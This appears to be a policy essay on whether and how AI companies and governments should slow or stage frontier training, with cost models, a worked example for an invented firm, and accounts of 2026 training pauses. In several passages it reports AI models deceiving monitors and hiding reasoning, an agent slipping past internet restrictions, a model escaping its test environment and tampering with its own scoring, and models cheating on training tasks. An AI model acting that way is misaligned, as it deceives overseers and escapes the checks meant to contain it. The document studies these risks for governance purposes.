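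Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh the wealth from very fast growth against the risk that a misaligned AI destroys humanity. They find that a society with a realistic aversion to risk should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If it could not reduce the risk to zero, it might prefer never to build the technology. That conclusion reverses only if extra wealth can go on increasing well-being without limit. However, their model assumes a single planner who decides for everybody, so it gives little guidance to a company that expects others to go ahead.

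### Keeping the ability to stop

Carlsmith mainly recommends building the ability to slow AI development before deciding whether to use it. Safety research takes time, and in some realistic cases there won't be enough time unless somebody slows down. He writes that anyone who admits such cases exist but opposes all restraint is in effect planning to die in them. The ability to slow down is worth having even for people who hope never to use it.

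On its own, a company can slow down until its competitors are about to catch up, or it can drop out of the race. Slowing down gains only as much time as its lead allows, and dropping out leaves the danger with whoever continues. So Carlsmith also wants governments to be able to restrain everyone. He is fairly hopeful about laws within one country, where a neutral agency could check each company's evidence of safety before it took the next step, much as agencies certify aircraft they don't build.

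Countries can best restrict one another's AI development by limiting the supply of advanced chips, which come from a few firms and are used in large data centres that are hard to hide. Carlsmith guesses that a broad coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. After that, better methods would make limits on chips less effective. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The pause might slow this progress by reducing research.

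The strongest objection is to what it would take to make brakes on AI development work. An international agency that decides when development may resume would have to examine each country's methods, and a rival's spies might work there. Detecting secret research on methods would need surveillance that Carlsmith himself finds frightening. The easiest way to avoid both problems is to put all advanced development into one project or under one dominant country, but then the brakes become a source of unchecked power. His most salient worries are this concentration of power and the chance that democracies would slow down while authoritarian states didn't.

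These objections apply much less strongly to measures a company adopts to restrain itself. A company that keeps an old checkpoint, secures its weights and rehearses switching off a model can stop without an international inspector. The weakness, as Carlsmith points out, is that competitors can carry on.

### Preparing to regulate without writing the rules

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should keep their options open by spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate AI while holding off on most regulation. Their argument assumes that AI may cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict its risks, that a technology with such military importance will need some oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

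They would first have companies publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a government agency, and later have outside auditors check both. The law would protect employees who reported dangers, even if no one had broken a law. Governments would also hire specialists at closer to industry salaries, test models themselves, and help companies protect their model weights. Of these proposals, better security would affect c most directly.

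Winter and Bullock's argument against early rules weakens the claim that limits are easy to loosen, because a law is harder to change than a company's own filter. Only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the threshold would have required a new law. They would rather let an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update the definition faster.

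An April 2026 essay warned that a government without the capacity to regulate might later act in a "hamfisted and overly harsh" way. The suspension of Fable 5 that June is a good example. The order was meant for foreign nationals but shut out everyone. A better prepared government might have asked only for the new classifier that eventually settled the matter.

Winter and Bullock respond to the possible objection that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They argue that gathering information and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise them. A less obvious problem is that keeping options open creates uncertainty for companies. A draft of Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended. If the prospect of a rule can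 have that effect, a government that reserves the right to regulate later is already affecting what companies build.

A more serious reply is that preparation does not prevent irreversible steps in the meantime. While officials are learning, a company may publish the weights of an agent that turns out to be dangerous, and officials will not be able to recall them, however much they have learned. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, with government contracts as an incentive, but a company that takes into account only a fraction of the harm has too little reason to follow them. Their caution about detailed rules is convincing where the rules concern things nobody understands yet. It is less convincing for a narrow requirement to secure the weights, because the value of that requirement doesn't depend on predicting what AI will do.

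### How much a slowdown would cost

People who propose slowing AI development usually promise to limit both the danger and the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator can do both. He models a laboratory that divides its computing between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. His scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. He allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

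He distinguishes the danger of running a model, which builds up with every month of use, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A pause stops the danger from creating stronger models while it lasts, but the danger from running existing models continues to build up. A pause that leaves risky models in service and does nothing else therefore adds to the danger.

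One policy is to use the pause for safety research and then repeat the development that would have happened anyway. The laboratory gives up less than it seems to, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. In one scenario, it doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory would spend half its computing power on stronger models. If it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth and use the rest for safety or for customers.

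Going at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe in this scenario. A version of the pause that puts all the spare computing into safety lowers it to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the policy to meet both of its commitments. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, and all of it in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, a 7.5-month pause is enough and the five-year loss is 4.1%.

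The whole comparison depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. His danger figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he fitted the productivity of safety research to them. He models the rival as a fixed deadline, though a real rival might speed up on seeing the leader pause. What researchers learn during the pause also has to hold for later, much stronger models. Before committing to a long delay, a regulator could partly test this by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

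## Setting limits on training and on use together

Decisions about training and use affect each other. Limits on use protect the public only while nobody else has the weights. Leaving a skill out of training also helps, but only until somebody adds it. A company therefore does better to make both decisions before it pays for a training run, while changing either is still cheap.

### From the tests to a decision

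1. Describe the skill as a list of tasks. Nobody can test a model for "autonomy", but anyone with the right tasks can check whether it finishes programming jobs that take a professional three days.
2. List everyone who could end up with a copy of the weights or a model distilled from them, including people the company never means to supply. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from a European think tank, cites Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread without Meta's intending it.
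3. Test removal on a small model. The protocol described earlier needs a model that already has the skill, so a company that waits to run it on the full-size model has already trained. A pilot costs far less, though its result may not carry over.
4. Pay a team to add the skill to the existing checkpoint, first on a small budget and then on a larger one, and record what each budget buys.
5. Estimate the four quantities in the rule (earnings from restricted use b, chance of danger p, chance of an uncontrolled copy c, harm from a copy L) and the cost of training K. People who don't sell the product should estimate p and L.
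6. Choose between waiting, training under limits, and training in stages with a test after each.
7. Save a checkpoint before each stage, along with the practice tasks and settings, and guard it as closely as the final weights.
8. Write down what evidence would loosen or tighten each limit, and who will judge it, before any results arrive.

Many companies already publish something like step 8 as if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Karnofsky (2024) defends the roughness of these documents in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature standards, so companies should publish a crude version, see where it fails and revise it, as they do with software. He would judge a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it resolves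 the questions it has listed as open.

### A closed release

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has a strong reasoning model that handles programming jobs of up to about four hours. Its customers want an agent that can finish three-day jobs alone.

Larkfield first trains a small pilot model on long tasks, then tries to remove the skill. After heavy retraining, 70% of the skill comes back, so the company assumes it can't remove the skill from a full-size model and could undo the training only by returning to the old checkpoint. Another team spends $3 million trying to add the skill to the reasoning model and gets it to complete some one-day jobs but no three-day ones.

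The company then makes its estimates. Selling the agent only to vetted customers would earn $300 million this year, after subtracting the harm its limits would miss. The chance that the agent is dangerous is 20%, the chance of an uncontrolled copy is 5% a year, a copy of a dangerous agent would do $30 billion of harm, and training costs $200 million. Under the rule, training now is right only if $300 million is more than

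20% × (5% × $30 billion + $200 million) = $340 million

Waiting is better, but only by $40 million. If the chance of theft were 4% instead of 5%, the right-hand side would fall to $280 million and waiting would no longer be better. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

Training in stages is less sensitive to this. Larkfield could spend $50 million teaching the model one-day jobs, test it for three months, and spend the other $150 million only if it passes. Suppose the test catches 60% of the agents that would be dangerous and never fails a safe one, and the company deletes any agent that fails. A copy of the one-day agent could do $4 billion of harm. As in the earlier example, the company learns whether the agent is safe before next year whatever it does, and a safe agent then earns $1.2 billion. All figures in the table are averages in millions of dollars.

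| Plan | Earnings this year | Cost of training | Loss from copies | Earnings next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then train if safe | 0 | 160 | 0 | 960 | 800 |
| Train fully now, restrict use | 300 | 200 | 300 | 960 | 760 |
| Train in stages, restrict use | 198 | 182 | 100 | 960 | 876 |

There is an 88% chance that the agent passes and the second stage goes ahead. In 8% of cases, the agent is dangerous but passes anyway, and these cases account for $90 million of the $100 million loss from copies. Going in stages is better than waiting as long as the chance of a copy is below 8.8%, so Larkfield can choose between them without knowing whether that chance is 4% or 5%.

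If the test catches fewer than about a quarter of dangerous agents, waiting is again better than this plan. That could easily happen if the danger appears only when an agent works for days, because the one-day agent would not show it.

If Larkfield goes ahead, it writes the conditions for changing its limits before the first results come in.

| Limit at the start | What would loosen it | What would tighten it |
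|---|---|---|
| Jobs of up to one working day | The agent passes the test between stages, and an outside team repeats the result | An agent hides a failed step from a customer |
| Vetted customers only | Staff can cut off one group of customers within an hour in a rehearsal | The company can't trace who sent a harmful request |
| No internet access | Monitoring catches nine in ten planted escape attempts | A real escape attempt gets past the monitor |
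| Weights on two guarded systems | Nothing; copying them elsewhere needs a new decision | An intruder reaches either system |

The numbers in such a table will be rough, which Karnofsky would accept. They are still useful, because a manager who wants to drop a limit in June has to explain why the figure chosen in January was wrong.

### The same model with open weights

If Larkfield publishes the three-day agent, the chance of an uncontrolled copy is 100%. The agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous and would do $30 billion of harm if it were, so the expected harm is $6 billion. Suppose publication would be worth $1.2 billion to the company and everybody who used the agent. Publishing then makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 4%, and a test would have to catch five in every six dangerous agents to lower the chance from 20% to 4%. Larkfield should keep the agent on its own servers,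 because it could not correct a mistake after publication and none of the limits in the last table would help.

Larkfield might still publish the reasoning model without the new training. Whether it should depends on how likely someone else is to add the skill. Suppose publication is worth $400 million to the company and its users. Each percentage point of likelihood adds $60 million of expected harm, so publishing is worthwhile only if the likelihood is below about 7%. If $3 million had been enough to produce a three-day agent, a capable outsider would almost certainly do it, and Larkfield should treat publishing the reasoning model as publishing the agent.

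The failure of the $3 million attempt is encouraging but not enough, since an attacker might spend $30 million or wait for better methods. Larkfield should repeat the attempt with a much larger budget and give its team recordings of the finished agent at work. If the company sells the agent while publishing the reasoning model, any customer can record the agent and train the model on the recordings, so the two releases are riskier together than either is alone.

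### Proposals not to build such agents at all

Some researchers would stop Larkfield whatever its estimates were. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Its main argument is that an agent trained to maximise its reward does best if nobody can withhold that reward, so an agent that plans far better than people do has a strong incentive to get them out of the way when it has the opportunity. The paper extends this argument to long-term planning agents built without reinforcement learning.

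They also expect tests to miss the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, explains that a tester who wants to know whether an agent would escape human control has to avoid giving it the chance. In Larkfield's calculation, this amounts to a test that catches no dangerous agents. Training in stages is then worth $750 million, less than training everything at once, and waiting is the best of the three plans.

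OpenAI's experience partly answers this concern, because its internal tests found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But tests find only the misconduct that a model fails to hide, and Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that plan much better than any human. There is some reason to think models have already begun hiding misconduct. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report in which unnamed sources described advanced internal models that concealed their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. Outsiders can't check this. If it is true, a developer should lower its estimate of how much its tests catch, and the choice between proceeding in stages and waiting depends on that estimate.

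The boundary is the weaker part of the proposal, because a law has to define "sufficiently capable" before anyone has built the agent. Regulators tend to set thresholds on the amount of computing instead. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that such thresholds date from a time when larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a US order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. Larkfield's first stage starts from a finished model, so a regulator who counted only pretraining would miss it, even though that stage makes the agent.

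*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much lower limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research on better training methods, and allow more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place only at monitored sites. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so models that people can already download exceeded the proposed limit. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. Their case rests on a risk of extinction, which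 they would not accept even at 10%, so they consider Larkfield's finer calculation irrelevant.

### An AI that explains and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the *Science* article, and his colleagues have also described an alternative for developers to build, called Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that would explain the available observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system learns to explain events, including human behaviour, without imitating people or trying to please them.

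Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is designed not to become an agent. Its training objective doesn't depend on the results of its interactions with the world. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast that sways an election, it can predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the single correct solution to its training problem. Experiments suggest that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception with more computing power.

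A model that only answers questions would make waiting more profitable. If Larkfield could earn $200 million from the same customers this year with such a model, restricted use of the agent would add just $100 million. Waiting would then be worth $56 million more than proceeding in stages.

Scientist AI is a research plan, though, and whether a question-answering system is kept from acting depends on who runs it. Somebody could put it in a simple scaffold that repeatedly asks which command is most likely to repair a program, then runs that command. The features above address agency that emerges inside the system, but they can't stop someone with a copy of the weights from doing this. A company that published a strong Scientist AI would face much the same question as one that published a reasoning model.

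Bengio and colleagues also suggest milder limits on agency, including narrow knowledge, a smaller range of permitted actions and short planning horizons. Larkfield would shorten the planning horizon if it stopped after the first stage.

### Company rules at release and during training

Most safety rules at AI companies were designed around the release of a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. A company with that rule alone could complete both of Larkfield's stages before any review was required. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development and call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

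The idea of a safety case has shifted in the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators expect this kind of argument in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to the decision to develop a system, which covers training and fine-tuning.

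OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea to training. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody can predict the way engineers predict how an aircraft will behave.

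*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, lists what OpenAI wants the documents and reviews to include. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must answer it. The reviewers are the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alarm in time. Everything the agents do goes into records that nobody can alter, and the leaders of a run answer for safety in their performance reviews.

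The individual veto is the strongest of these measures because a reviewer with doubts doesn't have to persuade a majority. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. Auditors and an internal oversight body, such as the safety and security committee, are supposed to have access to the documents, and the strength of this check depends heavily on whether they use that access. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

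By November the company had set three stages for a model, research, internal use and external use, with a safety review before each move to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits it to training frontier models without live internet access, and describes teams of its strongest models that try to break out of the training systems. The review before internal use comes sooner than release rules would require, but Larkfield's question arises even earlier, during research, when the skill appears.

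A safety case for training, unlike one for release, describes a system that doesn't exist yet. Training in stages helps, because a one-day agent provides evidence about a three-day one. In August, OpenAI similarly ran smaller-scale training to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour before restarting its largest run. However good the evidence, a reviewer who approves a safety case decides only that the risk is acceptable. Nothing in the published guidelines requires anyone to consider whether waiting would be better.

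### Whether restraint in training lasts

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

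Karnofsky's defence of early, imperfect commitments only partly applies to changes like this. A company that learns its trigger was badly designed should rewrite it. But a competitor's progress is not evidence that a model is safer than the company thought, and a promise that lapses when rivals are close gives no protection when companies are most tempted to hurry. The rivals argument from the previous section might still justify the change, but only if the company believes the harm would probably happen anyway.

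The companies have nevertheless slowed some training down.

| Company and month in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its practice tasks for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
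| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk practice tasks | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | No fixed end |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused its riskier practice tasks, though most of that training had resumed by then.

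These pauses were short compared with the seven and a half months in Gan's central case, and OpenAI's first did not solve the problem. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that about three weeks later an agent in training slipped through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused again. He suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancelled release by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after Google had announced Gemini 4, so the exception arguably applied.

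Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump work against a coordinated slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei answered that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. In a November essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

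The November delay moved the start of pretraining to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around Anthropic's weights. Better security lowers c in the rule, which is a good use of six weeks. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its stock market listing, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay made headlines. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did delay something.

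Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on stronger models during the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. A technique for making a model follow instructions over several days could be classed as safety research or as research on stronger models.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing has to be predictable and verifiable, whereas companies had so far made ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give outside evaluators office space, badges and laptops. These evaluators could confirm when a training run starts, if the company lets them publish the date. This modest step would meet the objection that outsiders cannot see a pause. Outside evidence is even more useful because staff inside the companies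 disagree. According to Business Standard, some want to restrict access to the strongest models, while others doubt that the companies should train stronger ones at all until safety methods improve.

### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Testing only the finished model | There are no scores for any checkpoint between pretraining and release |
| Ignoring alarms about practice tasks | Reviewers dismiss most flags as false, and nobody rechecks a sample |
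| Taking a low score for removal | The report on unlearning includes no retraining |
| Keeping a checkpoint nobody can use | Staff have never rebuilt a product from it, or the settings are missing |
| Writing a trigger that can't fire | It relies on words such as "adequate", with no number and no named judge |
| Loosening a limit for an unrelated reason | The decision cites a rival's launch and no new evidence about danger |
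| Reusing old estimates | The figure for the chance of danger is the same for two generations of models |

If a company tests only the finished model, it finds faults late and has to discard more training to remove them. Anthropic didn't detect until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on its practice tasks. With better monitoring, it lost three days on Mythos Preview.

The tasks a model trains on also matter. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training tasks in its production mix for faults that included scoring programs a model could fool. To see what such tasks do, it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model had misbehaved less before that training. Anthropic had tools to find faulty tasks, but it found that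 human reviewers had sometimes approved tasks the tools had correctly flagged. A company that tests only at release might miss the resulting behaviour, and even if it saw it, it wouldn't know which of thousands of tasks had caused it.
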